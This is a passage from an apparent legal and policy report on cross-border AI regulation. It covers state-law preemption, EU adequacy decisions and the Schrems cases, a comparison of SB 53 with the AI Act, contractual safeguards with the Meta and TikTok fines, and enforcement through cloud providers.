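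This is a prediction, and nobody has yet documented a company that chose an AI sandbox for its leniency. Choosing a lenient sandbox would matter little for frontier models, whose developers answer to the AI Office, and more for companies that build hiring or credit systems on top of them. Ahern wants the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, to issue common rules and guidance so that the same question gets the same answer in Lisbon and Warsaw. She does not propose a single EU sandbox.

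### State laws and federal preemption in the United States

American developers can also try to change which authority enforces the rules. The United States has no lead authority for AI, so California enforces its frontier AI law against any developer within its courts' reach, and New York does the same with its own. A developer cannot escape California's law by reincorporating in Texas, but it can try to persuade the federal government to preempt, or override, the state laws.

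Congress could block state AI laws by statute but has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. President Trump then acted through Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation* (Fattahi, 2026) describes the order's main tools. An AI Litigation Task Force challenges state laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish an assessment of state laws, with Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as a particular target. States that keep targeted laws risk losing some federal funds.

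An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Only Congress or a court can do that, and a court needs a legal ground, such as a conflict with a federal statute or an excessive burden on trade between states. The first ground is hard to use because there is no federal frontier safety statute for SB 53 to conflict with. The second is more promising for the task force, but California can answer that its law mostly requires developers to publish and report, and does not dictate how they build a model.

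The dispute was still open in December 2026, and SB 53 remained in force. Even if the task force never wins a case, the order may deter small states that depend on federal money from passing a law.

Supporters of preemption have a fair point about cost, since a developer may have to comply with several state laws that define the same incident differently. Preemption would solve that if a federal regulator took over. But if Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, the United States would have the problem that critics see in the Rome judgment, where one authority lost its power and no other clearly acquired it.

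### Criteria for choosing an enforcer

Lawmakers can assign enforcement to the state that hosts the company, to a central body, or to every state where the product has effects. The best choice depends on the kind of rule.

Host-state enforcement makes sense when the evidence is in the company's offices and the host has little to lose by being strict. Irish officials, unlike Italian ones, can walk into a Dublin headquarters. This advantage is small for frontier models, because a European headquarters may hold neither the training logs nor the engineers. The host still has an economic stake, though, and a country should not be the only enforcer against companies that supply a large part of its tax revenue.

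A central body is better when there are few companies, the work needs rare skills and the same facts matter to everyone, as is the case with testing frontier models. It would be wasteful for 27 countries to each hire specialists to test the same model for the same dangerous abilities, and most could not find the people. The drawback is that if the central office is understaffed or intimidated, enforcement suffers in all 27 countries. Lawmakers can limit this risk by giving the office its own budget, deadlines for acting on complaints, and a duty to publish its reasons when it closes a case.

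Shared enforcement suits harms that differ from place to place, such as a chatbot that gives wrong advice about local elections. It also protects against a captured or idle regulator, because another can act. But it multiplies costs for developers, and small authorities may duplicate each other's work or wait for each other to start. The EDPB's power to overrule Ireland's regulator shows that other regulators can correct a lenient decision. That power did much less to speed up slow decisions, so any shared system needs deadlines from the beginning.

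Whichever model lawmakers choose, the OpenAI case shows why the law should either fix the competent authority on the day a case formally opens or state that a new lead authority takes over responsibility for earlier conduct along with the file. The EDPB instead chose the date of the final decision, partly so that the authority that decides a case can also enforce its decision. That works for a company that moves for ordinary business reasons, but it lets a company under investigation change its regulator until the day before it is fined. The second option would keep decision and enforcement with the same authority and still let that authority punish violations at launch. Every affected state should keep its emergency powers in either case, since the Italian order of March 2023 changed ChatGPT faster than anything that followed.

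## Recognizing another country's rules as equivalent

A regulator that cannot reach a developer's engineers or training logs may be able to rely on a foreign regulator that can. Under equivalence, one state accepts compliance with another state's rules as compliance with its own. The EU has done this for personal data since 2000 through adequacy decisions, which let data flow freely to countries whose data protection the European Commission has approved. The Court of Justice struck down the first two decisions on the United States, and a challenge to the third was pending in late 2026.

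### How the Commission makes an adequacy decision

Article 45 of the GDPR, in the chapter *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*, lets the Commission approve a whole country, a territory or a single sector. The Commission must consider:

- the country's laws and how it applies them, including its security laws, its authorities' access to personal data, and whether people can enforce their rights in court;
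- whether an independent regulator exists there, works effectively and has adequate powers;
- the country's international commitments on data protection.

The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page describes four steps. The Commission drafts a proposal, the European Data Protection Board gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the draft, and the Commission adopts it. A qualified majority of member states can block a draft, but the opinions of the Board and the European Parliament are only advisory. In May 2023 the Parliament voted 306 to 27 for a resolution urging the Commission not to approve the current American arrangement. The Commission approved it two months later, about seven months after publishing the draft.

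By mid-2026, sixteen countries and territories had a decision in force, along with one international organization, the European Patent Organisation. Brazil joined the list in January 2026.

The Commission must monitor each country continuously and review each decision at least every four years. If protection is no longer adequate, it must suspend, amend or repeal the decision as far as necessary, and do so immediately in urgent cases. It must also open talks with the country to fix the problem. A repeal does not make past transfers unlawful.

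Reviews have been slower in practice. The Commission published its first review of the eleven decisions made under the 1995 directive in January 2024, when the oldest was more than 23 years old. Its first review of the South Korean decision came out in July 2026, four years and seven months after adoption. The British decision of 2021 would have expired unless the Commission acted. The Commission needed a six-month extension to finish its work and renewed the decision in December 2025.

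National regulators cannot overrule an adequacy decision. If someone complains that a country's protection is inadequate, the regulator must investigate and, if it agrees, go to a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. Only the Court of Justice can declare the decision invalid.

### The meaning of essential equivalence

The 1995 directive required an "adequate" level of protection without defining it. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a foreign country must in fact ensure protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though it need not be identical. The country's methods may differ as long as they work in practice, so one that relied more on private lawsuits could pass if people won them. A country that copied the GDPR word for word but gave its regulator no staff should fail.

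The court reasoned that without such a standard, companies could easily escape EU protection by sending data abroad for processing. Essential equivalence is in that sense a rule against jurisdiction shopping, and the reasoning behind it applies well beyond personal data. The court thought the standard important enough to require strict review of the Commission's findings.

### Safe Harbor and the surveillance nobody assessed

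Safe Harbor was a set of privacy principles that the US Department of Commerce issued and the European Commission approved in July 2000. American companies certified that they followed the principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, could act against those that broke that commitment.

In 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed how US intelligence agencies collected data from American internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then asked the Irish regulator to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. The regulator declined to investigate, partly because the Commission had already found American protection adequate. The case reached the CJEU, which declared Safe Harbor invalid in October 2015.

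The principles bound only the companies that signed up to them, not US agencies, and a company had to disregard them whenever they conflicted with national security requirements. The Commission had made no finding about limits on surveillance or remedies for Europeans, and the FTC could hear only commercial disputes. The court did not examine whether the privacy principles themselves were adequate, because the Commission had never established that the United States as a whole ensured adequate protection.

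### Privacy Shield and the missing remedy

Before approving Privacy Shield in July 2016, the European Commission did assess American surveillance law and concluded that its limits and remedies were sufficient. The US government had also created an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance.

Schrems brought a second case, *Facebook Ireland and Schrems*, and in July 2020 the CJEU rejected the Commission's conclusion on two grounds. The first was the breadth of the surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. A special court approved whole surveillance programs once a year but did not check whether agencies were targeting the right individuals. The law set no limits that protected people outside the United States.

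The other ground was the lack of a remedy. A presidential directive restricted surveillance, but the US government conceded to the court that nobody could enforce it by suing. The ombudsperson reported to the secretary of state, had no special protection against dismissal and could not give binding orders to the intelligence agencies. The lack of a guarantee against interference with the ombudsperson's work was enough for the CJEU, which did not need evidence that anyone had interfered.

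The ruling took effect the same day, although more than 5,000 companies were using Privacy Shield. The CJEU saw no need for a grace period because the GDPR's last-resort exceptions would still allow some transfers. Most companies switched to standard contractual clauses, which the court upheld with extra conditions.

### The Data Privacy Framework

The United States responded with Executive Order 14086 in October 2022. According to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, the order strengthened the privacy safeguards on intelligence gathering, and a regulation from the attorney general created the Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The Review Court can make binding decisions, which the ombudsperson could not. On this basis the Commission approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review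 of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, the first review, in October 2024, concluded that the American authorities had put the necessary elements in place. It also recommended that regulators on both sides write common guidance.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, had already sued to annul the decision. He argued that the Review Court was not independent because the executive had created it, and that US agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorization. The EU's General Court dismissed his case on September 3, 2025. It found that the rules on appointing the Review Court's judges and running the court included several guarantees of independence, according to heise's *Judgment*. It also noted that the Commission had committed to keep monitoring the American rules and could act if they changed.

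The General Court judged American law as it stood in July 2023. IDPC's *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, describes the ruling as confirming that protection was adequate on the date of adoption. Before the ruling, in January 2025, President Trump had fired three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has a role in reviewing the new complaints system, leaving the board with too few members to act. EU Law Analysis (2025), an academic blog, notes that the CJEU had previously assessed adequacy decisions on the facts at the time of the court case. The CJEU said in 2015 that judges must also take account of what happened after a decision was adopted. If it keeps to that rule, it will have to consider changes since July 2023, including the firings.

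Schrems's campaign group, noyb, criticized the ruling in *EU-US Data Transfers*. Schrems called Latombe's challenge "rather narrow", and the group objected that the Review Court's independence was guaranteed only by a presidential order.

Latombe appealed in October 2025 on four grounds (Official Journal of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). Two concern the Review Court, which he says is neither independent nor a tribunal established by law. The others concern bulk collection without prior authorization and the president's power to update its permitted purposes in secret. The CJEU had not ruled by November 2026. None of the grounds mentions the FTC, which has since become the framework's most visible weakness.

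### Trump v. Slaughter

On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove FTC commissioners without cause. This overruled a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect them. The case did not concern data transfers, but the FTC enforces the promises companies make under the framework. noyb (2026) counted more than 250 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and argued that no other American body could replace it.

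On July 31 the EDPB's chair wrote to the EU justice commissioner, Michael McGrath. In her letter, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026), she pointed out that the European Commission's decision expressly relies on the rule that the president may remove the five FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. She asked the European Commission to assess closely whether the decision still works as intended.

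It is unclear whether the Commission ever answered the letter. According to Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, officials from both sides responded to the concern at a privacy conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Department of Commerce, saw no practical effect because the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments. He added that a complaint normally goes through the company, an independent dispute body and arbitration before it reaches the FTC. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the assessment was continuing. She thought the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access to data, and did not affect contracts and other transfer tools.

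Greenstein is probably right about day-to-day enforcement, but his argument may not satisfy a court. Article 45 requires the Commission to consider whether the other country has an independent regulator, and in 2020 the CJEU counted the ombudsperson's lack of protection from dismissal against Privacy Shield. A defender of the framework could answer that the ombudsperson was supposed to replace a court, whereas the FTC only supervises companies. That difference is real, but EU law also treats independence as essential for data protection regulators.

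The effect on the Review Court is more contested. noyb reads *Slaughter* as prohibiting independent bodies throughout the executive branch. Propp and Swire disagree in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*. They argue that the Review Court judges' protection comes from a regulation that the attorney general issued, whereas the Supreme Court struck down a limit that Congress had placed on the president. But because the executive gave the judges this protection voluntarily, it can also withdraw it.

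More than 3,700 organizations had joined the framework by November 2026. Schrems was preparing a new challenge based on *Slaughter*. If it succeeds, these organizations will lose their legal basis for transfers as abruptly as Privacy Shield's users did, because of a dispute over a commissioner's dismissal that did not involve them.

### Applying the data cases to frontier AI

Each American arrangement was challenged over government power, while the privacy rules for companies drew far less criticism. An equivalence finding for AI would have a similar weakness. Suppose the EU accepted a foreign country's safety tests for frontier models, and that country's government then ordered a developer to conceal a dangerous capability because its military wanted to use it. The test reports sent to Brussels would be wrong even though the law on testing had not changed.

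*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defense and national security recur across the countries it covered. Governments often regulate AI in those areas through unpublished instruments, so officials assessing a foreign AI law may be unable to tell whether any rules apply there. The EU's own AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would be awkward for the EU to demand more from other countries.

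Regulatory independence would also be a different issue for AI than for data protection. The EU's treaties require data protection authorities to be independent, which is why the *Slaughter* ruling worries European regulators. No similar rule covers supervision of frontier models, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. The EU could still insist that a foreign AI regulator be free from political orders, but its own supervision does not fully meet that standard.

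Legal challenges to AI equivalence decisions might be rarer than challenges to data-protection ones. Schrems could bring his cases because the data were his and EU law gives him a fundamental right to their protection. Nobody has a comparable right to have a chatbot tested for its ability to help build weapons. An AI equivalence decision could therefore survive longer than Privacy Shield did, even if it should be struck down. Lawmakers who want such decisions should give a body such as the European Parliament or a panel of independent scientists the power to force a review.

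### Certifying countries

An adequacy decision is one power's judgment of another. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed that many states make the judgment together. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, as meeting minimum standards for civilian AI. The proposal works in these steps:

1. A group of states creates the organization, which writes the standards with national regulators.
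2. Each state puts the standards into its own law. One option is a system of licenses for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for the firms that train them, and for data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centers could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms.
3. The organization checks whether each state has adopted the rules and can enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, already assesses countries on results as well as legislation.
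4. Certified states refuse to import AI products whose supply chains involve an uncertified country.
5. They can also refuse to export chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
6. In a stronger version, a state must write these trade restrictions into its own law in order to be certified.

The last step addresses a common weakness of international agreements, which is that punishing a country for breaking the rules usually takes political effort, so governments leave it to one another. If every member's law already includes the restrictions, enforcement happens by default and stopping it takes effort. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow, and the agreement could shrink to its weaker version or collapse.

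Civil aviation is a close model for this kind of recognition. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international safety standards and can ban a country's airlines if its authority does not. Countries can also act alone. In 2015, after a Russian charter flight crashed in the Sinai desert, Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh without waiting for an international body to decide.

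If country B, where the invented developer Marram trains, had no certificate, certified states would refuse Marram's products however careful the company was. Marram would have to move its training or persuade B to adopt the standards, and B would have a reason to listen because it would otherwise lose Marram's business. This reverses the usual pressure of jurisdiction shopping, since a country attracts developers by being strict enough to be certified. The approach is unfair to careful companies in uncertified countries, though a government may prefer that unfairness to assessing each company from abroad.

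A customs officer cannot tell from a file of model weights where the model was trained. The licensing system would partly solve this, because data centers in certified countries would have to track and report frontier training. An importing state could ask the developer for a matching record and refuse any model that lacked one. The developer would bear the burden of proof, whereas in the *Getty* case in London it fell on the party trying to show where training had happened. People could still download published weights from an uncertified country, but the records requirement could deter companies from building products on them.

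A certifying body that inspected frontier developers could leak their secrets. Under the proposal, the home country's regulator would inspect developers, and the certifying body would assess the regulator. Smaller states could ask the certifying body to monitor companies for them, but they would keep the power to punish. Some risk of leaks would remain, because the people writing the standards would need to know a good deal about how developers train their models.

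No such organization exists. The major powers agreed on aviation safety because none of them wanted planes to crash. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that those powers' interests in AI are further apart, and that some might use monitoring to learn about rivals' models.

### Foreign testing bodies under the AI Act

The AI Act already allows a narrow kind of recognition. Some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric tools and AI in medical devices, must be checked by a "notified body", an organization that an EU state has authorized to assess products before sale. Article 39 lets bodies in other countries do this work if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the same requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance.

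Under Article 39 of the AI Act, the EU can make an agreement to recognize another country's testing bodies without recognizing its rules as equivalent. If the EU made such an agreement with Canada, a laboratory in Toronto could check a Canadian company's medical AI for the European market, using the AI Act rather than Canadian law. This would save the company travel to Europe and perhaps some money. Nobody would have to decide whether Canada's legal system is as protective as Europe's, which is the question on which Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield failed.

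It does nothing for frontier models, because their developers answer directly to the AI Office and do not need a certificate from a notified body before sale. Lawmakers could extend the idea by authorizing foreign institutes to run the tests the AI Office relies on, which would probably be easier to defend than accepting a foreign law as a whole.

Politics can disrupt even the recognition of testers. Switzerland and the EU had long accepted each other's checks on medical devices. In May 2021 the Swiss government broke off talks on a broader treaty with the EU, and the arrangement for devices lapsed the same day because the two sides had not updated it for new EU rules. Swiss manufacturers then needed a representative in the EU and new labels, although their devices had not become less safe.

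### Comparing SB 53 with the AI Act

California's SB 53 is a good test of equivalence because it covers many of the same developers as the AI Act and addresses similar dangers. It is only one state's law, but Article 45 of the GDPR allows adequacy decisions on a territory within a country, and an equivalence rule for AI could do the same. The comparison below assumes a model and a developer large enough for SB 53's heaviest duties to apply.

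| Duty | AI Act, models with systemic risk | SB 53, large developers | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and reduce systemic risks | Write, publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk; publish a summary of the assessments at release | Depends on the developer's framework |
| **Incident reporting** | Report serious incidents without undue delay; the code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Partly |
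| **Security** | Adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Describe in the framework how the company secures unreleased weights | No, because there is no minimum standard |
| **Regulator access** | The AI Office can demand documents and test the model itself | The state receives reports and summaries but has no special power to test | No |
| **Penalties** | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal from the market | Up to $1 million per violation | No |

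SB 53 leaves most of the substance of testing to the developer. The developer's framework must explain how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does about that risk, and the developer must then follow the framework. California can punish a developer that breaks its own rules or makes misleading statements about them, but it has much less basis for acting against one whose rules were weak from the start. SB 53 also covers a narrower range of harms than the AI Act. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The AI Act's systemic risks also include serious effects on fundamental rights.

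The deadlines for reporting incidents look similar in California and the EU, but the rules differ on which incidents must be reported. Under California's SB 53, theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days. If someone stole the weights of a Californian company's best model and was not known to have used them, an EU that relied on Californian reports might not learn of the theft until someone was hurt.

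Even when a Californian developer reports, the information may stay in the United States. SB 53 lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list foreign regulators. Any equivalence decision would need a separate agreement on sharing reports. Otherwise, the AI Office would be relying on a regulator whose files it could not see.

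The penalties under the AI Act and SB 53 differ too much to have the same effect. The large hypothetical firm from the discussion of avoidance faces a fine of up to 600 million euros under the AI Act and would save 30 million by evading. If California had a one in ten chance of catching the firm and would then prove ten violations, the expected fine would be about $1 million. Lawsuits and bad publicity would add to the deterrent, but the statutory penalty would hardly affect the firm's decision. SB 53 also gives California no power to take a model off the market.

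California's SB 53 is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because it covers models that a company uses only internally in California and the AI Act probably does not. If California accepted compliance with the AI Act as compliance with SB 53, it would lose oversight of those models. Either jurisdiction could therefore create a gap by recognizing the other's rules as equivalent.

The EU and Californian laws come closest to matching in what they require developers to publish. A developer could write one safety document that satisfies both, and the AI Office could accept as evidence a risk assessment the developer prepared for California, without treating the Californian law as equivalent.

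California's SB 53 offers a useful model for going a little further. It lets the state's emergency services office designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then counts as complying with the state's reporting rule, but breaking the federal standard also breaks California law, so the state keeps its power to punish. A European version could accept a foreign reporting form or test method on the same terms.

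### Whether to recognize foreign AI rules

The practical case for equivalence is that duplicate rules cost money and add little safety. A developer that has run a careful test for one regulator learns little by repeating it in a different format for another. Lower costs can also bring in companies that would otherwise stay outside the law. The small invented firm with no office in Europe faces a compliance cost of 40 million euros and would comply only if that fell below 12 million. If the EU accepted work the firm had done at home, and this covered three quarters of the cost, the firm would have to spend only 10 million and would be better off complying.

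Equivalence can also push other countries to raise their standards. Data protection offers some evidence of this, since access to the EU market seems to have influenced governments that court judgments alone could not reach. South Korea reorganized its data protection authority and made it more independent in 2020, after doubts about its independence had delayed an EU adequacy decision, and obtained the decision in 2021. Japan adopted extra rules for data from the EU to get its own decision. Even the United States, which was reluctant to let Europeans complain about its surveillance, went from offering them no remedy to creating an ombudsperson and then a body that can issue binding orders.

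The incentive works only if the EU is prepared to refuse recognition, and its record with the United States is not encouraging. The Commission approved two arrangements for transferring personal data that the CJEU found inadequate, then adopted a third over the Parliament's objections. Refusal was unattractive because so much trade was at stake. The same would be true for AI, since American companies supply many of the models that European businesses use. A government that wants leniency would also find it easier to bargain over one equivalence decision than over every investigation.

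SB 53 and the AI Office's enforcement powers are also very new, both dating from 2026. Essential equivalence requires protection that works in practice, and there is hardly any practice to examine. SB 53 might not last, since the federal government is trying to have state AI laws struck down. It would be risky for the Commission to let European supervision lapse because of a law that a federal court could block or Congress could override.

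The hardest problem is that a state cannot undo everything it allowed while a finding of equivalence was in force. When the CJEU struck down Privacy Shield, companies could at least stop sending new data. If the EU accepted another country's approval of a model and later learned that the tests were worthless, the developer could shut off a hosted model the same day but could not recall published weights.

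Given that difference, recognizing foreign test results seems reasonable for hosted models, as long as the AI Office keeps its power to demand documents, run its own tests and order a model off the market. For models whose weights a developer plans to publish, the AI Office should check the results itself before release. In either case, the recognition decision should, like the British one, expire after a few years unless the Commission renews it. It should also list the events that trigger an immediate review, such as the repeal of the foreign law or the loss of its regulator's power to investigate. If recognition ends, companies should have a fixed period to adjust, which the court did not give users of Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield.

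## Binding developers and their customers by contract

Where no adequacy decision exists, EU law lets a company protect transferred data by contract. The foreign recipient promises to follow European rules and agrees that European regulators and courts can enforce that promise. For example, a company in Manila can agree to inspections that a regulator in Madrid would otherwise have no power to carry out.

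### How standard contractual clauses work

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021) contains the current standard contractual clauses for transferring personal data. The contract is between an exporter covered by the GDPR and an importer whose handling of the data falls outside it. The parties choose one of four modules, depending on whether each of them decides how to use the data (a controller) or handles it for someone else (a processor). They may add terms but cannot change the clauses, which override any conflicting agreement between them. No regulator has to approve the contract, so even small firms can sign one quickly.

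Suppose a Spanish hotel chain hires a call center in Manila and gives it access to guests' bookings. The call center then has four main duties:

- It may use the data only on the chain's documented instructions, and must delete or return the data when the work ends.
- It must keep the data secure and tell the chain about any breach.
- It must show the chain that it is complying, and allow audits.
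- It may pass the data to another company outside the EU only under conditions, the main one being that the other company accepts the same clauses. This applies even if that company is across the street in Manila.

Unlike an ordinary contract, these clauses give rights to people who did not sign, so they can be enforced even if neither company complains about a breach. A guest can enforce most of them against either company and claim compensation, and the companies must choose the law of a member state that allows this. The call center also agrees to answer the Spanish regulator's questions, submit to its audits and carry out its decisions. If the call center ignored a Spanish judgment, the guest would need a Philippine court to enforce it. It would be easier to sue the hotel chain, which is liable to guests for damage the call center causes.

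A multinational with hundreds of subsidiaries would need many of these contracts, so the GDPR also allows binding corporate rules. The group writes one privacy code that binds every member company and its employees worldwide and provides for staff training, internal audits and complaint handling. The lead authority approves the code after the EDPB gives an opinion, and approval often takes more than a year. A member company in the EU must accept liability for breaches by members outside the EU, and is exempt only if it proves that the foreign member did not cause the damage. People whose data the group holds can enforce the rules in EU courts. The rules cover only the group, so a transfer to an outside supplier still needs standard clauses or another safeguard.

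### Checking whether foreign law defeats the contract

The CJEU's second Schrems judgment struck down Privacy Shield and upheld the standard clauses, but it recognized that a contract between two companies cannot bind a foreign government. An exporter must therefore check whether the destination's law and practice would prevent the importer from keeping its promises. If they would, the exporter must either add safeguards that solve the problem or stop the transfer.

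The Commission wrote this duty into the 2021 clauses. Both parties warrant that they have no reason to believe local law prevents the importer from complying. The importer must report any government demand for the data where it can, and must challenge any demand it has reasonable grounds to think unlawful.

Suppose Marram, the invented developer, keeps its European users' conversations on servers at its Lisbon subsidiary. It wants engineers in country A to read some of them to find out why its chatbot fails. Remote access counts as a transfer, so the Lisbon company has to make an assessment:

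1. It describes the transfer. Forty engineers will read conversations that often mention illness, money and family.
2. It chooses a legal tool. The Lisbon company and its parent in A sign the standard clauses.
3. It examines law and practice in A, where a security statute lets the interior ministry demand data from any company, in secret and without a judge. Marram looks for court rulings, reports by oversight bodies and evidence of demands to similar firms. Its own record of never having received one counts only under strict conditions.
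4. It looks for safeguards. Encryption would protect a backup stored in A if the key stayed in Lisbon, but engineers cannot debug conversations they cannot read. Lisbon could delete names and account numbers first, though people often identify themselves in what they write.
5. It decides. If the ministry could obtain the conversations and no safeguard prevents this, the transfer cannot go ahead. Marram could hire engineers in Lisbon instead.
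6. It records its reasoning, which the regulator can ask to see, and repeats the assessment if A's law changes.

Requiring data exporters to assess foreign surveillance law asks a lot of small firms. The European Commission, with its own lawyers and direct access to American officials, twice approved arrangements that the CJEU found inadequate, and an ordinary company is unlikely to judge better. One argument for the duty is that an exporter, unlike the Commission, knows what data it is sending and why, and can choose not to send it.

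### The decisions against Meta and TikTok

In May 2023 the Irish regulator (DPC) fined Meta 1.2 billion euros, a record under the GDPR, for sending Facebook users' data to the United States. Meta had signed the 2021 clauses and added its own safeguards. ITPro's *Meta to fight “unjustified” record $1.3 billion GDPR fine* reports the DPC's finding that the transfers still did not address the risks to people's fundamental rights. Meta remained subject to American surveillance law, which a contract between two Meta companies could not override.

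The DPC gave Meta five months to stop sending new data to the United States and six months to stop unlawfully processing, including storing, the data already there. The DPC had wanted only the first order. Four other national regulators objected, arguing that Meta should also pay a fine, and the EDPB required both the fine and the second order. In July 2023, before either deadline, the Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework. This gave Meta a new legal basis for the transfers, which continued.

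Meta appealed in Ireland and sued the EDPB in the EU's General Court. It was unclear for several years whether a company could challenge the EDPB directly. In February 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) that it could, which allowed Meta's case to go ahead, according to Newman's *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling* (2026). Meta cannot have paid yet, since companies had paid barely 20 million euros of all the DPC's fines by September, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

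TikTok told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it stored European users' data outside China, but employees in China could access the data remotely. In May 2025, after an inquiry of more than three and a half years, the DPC fined TikTok 530 million euros. According to a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025), this was the first enforcement decision on data transfers to concern China, and the first to concern remote access rather than storage.

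The DPC's deputy commissioner said TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" essentially equivalent protection, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland fines TikTok €530 million for data transfers to China*. TikTok's own assessment had found that Chinese laws on terrorism and espionage differed materially from EU standards, but in the DPC's view TikTok had not dealt with the consequences. TikTok's 2021 privacy policy also did not name China. The DPC gave TikTok six months to comply or suspend the transfers. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* adds that TikTok disclosed in 2025 that some European data had been stored in China, contrary to its earlier assurances.

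An appeal in Ireland automatically suspends a fine but not an order, so TikTok asked the High Court to stay the order. Irish Legal News' *High Court* reports that the court granted the stay in November 2025, on conditions that included telling users about the DPC's decision. RTÉ reports that the Supreme Court left the stay in place in April 2026.

The High Court ruled on the violations in June 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026). TikTok argued that an exporter only has to satisfy itself that the data are safe. The court thought this unworkable and held that the exporter must be able to demonstrate that they are. It also held that a regulator may fault an assessment for a gap without making its own study of the foreign country's law. But it found that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and had dismissed TikTok's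 extra privacy measures without giving a reason. The court upheld the findings of violations, canceled the corrective orders and told the DPC to reconsider them. In July it referred four questions about GDPR fines to the CJEU, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*, so the fine may not be settled for some time.

Contracts have a poor record of stopping data transfers. TikTok could still send data to China almost five years after the inquiry began. The June judgment is more encouraging on proof, because the DPC had to show only that TikTok's assessment was inadequate, not that a Chinese official had ever read a European's data. A similar duty to assess and document would put the burden of proof on an AI developer, which has the records, rather than on a claimant such as Getty.

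### Contracts between developers, cloud providers and customers

Frontier developers already work through contracts, including those with the cloud providers whose servers they rent, so lawmakers could attach similar clauses to these contracts. A developer that keeps a model with systemic risk on rented servers can meet the AI Act's security duty only if the provider promises to help. Each developer currently negotiates these promises for itself. Fixed minimum terms would stop a developer from trading security for a lower price, and could let the AI Office audit foreign data centers, a right the Act does not give it.

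In some cases, the AI Act already requires a contract between a developer and a company that builds on its model. If a recruitment software firm uses a developer's model to build a tool for ranking job applicants, which is a high-risk system, Article 25(4) requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs from the developer to comply with the Act. The AI Office may publish template terms, but using them is voluntary. A small firm may therefore get only the developer's standard terms, and the agreement gives applicants no rights.

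Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, it requires a developer that publishes its weights to sign an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on them, including firms it has never heard of.

Contracts also restrict what customers do. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models' answers to build competing models, but the White House accuses Moonshot of distilling them anyway. A developer can close the account of a customer who breaks such a term, but only if it detects the breach, and a customer who gave a false name is hard to sue.

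For downloadable weights, the license takes the place of the contract. Some open-weight models are released under Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which prohibit listed harmful uses and require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions. This requirement resembles the rule on onward transfers in the standard clauses, but the licenses give regulators and victims no right to enforce it. Developers can also use a license to limit their exposure to a regulator's law, as Meta did by excluding European licensees from some Llama models.

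### The proposal for checks by cloud providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed making cloud companies responsible for part of the enforcement. Governments already use private companies this way. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines check passengers' identities and turn some away. Heim and colleagues wanted the companies that supply computing power for frontier training to take on four roles:

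- secure the models and data on their servers;
- keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power;
- verify customers' identities and some of what they report about their work;
- cut off customers that break the rules.

They argued that cloud companies already have most of the information they need. Billing records and basic technical data probably show whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing power it has used. These records do not show what data went into the training or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities. To learn that, the cloud company would need access to the customer's code and data, or new methods of proving facts about a computation without revealing its contents.

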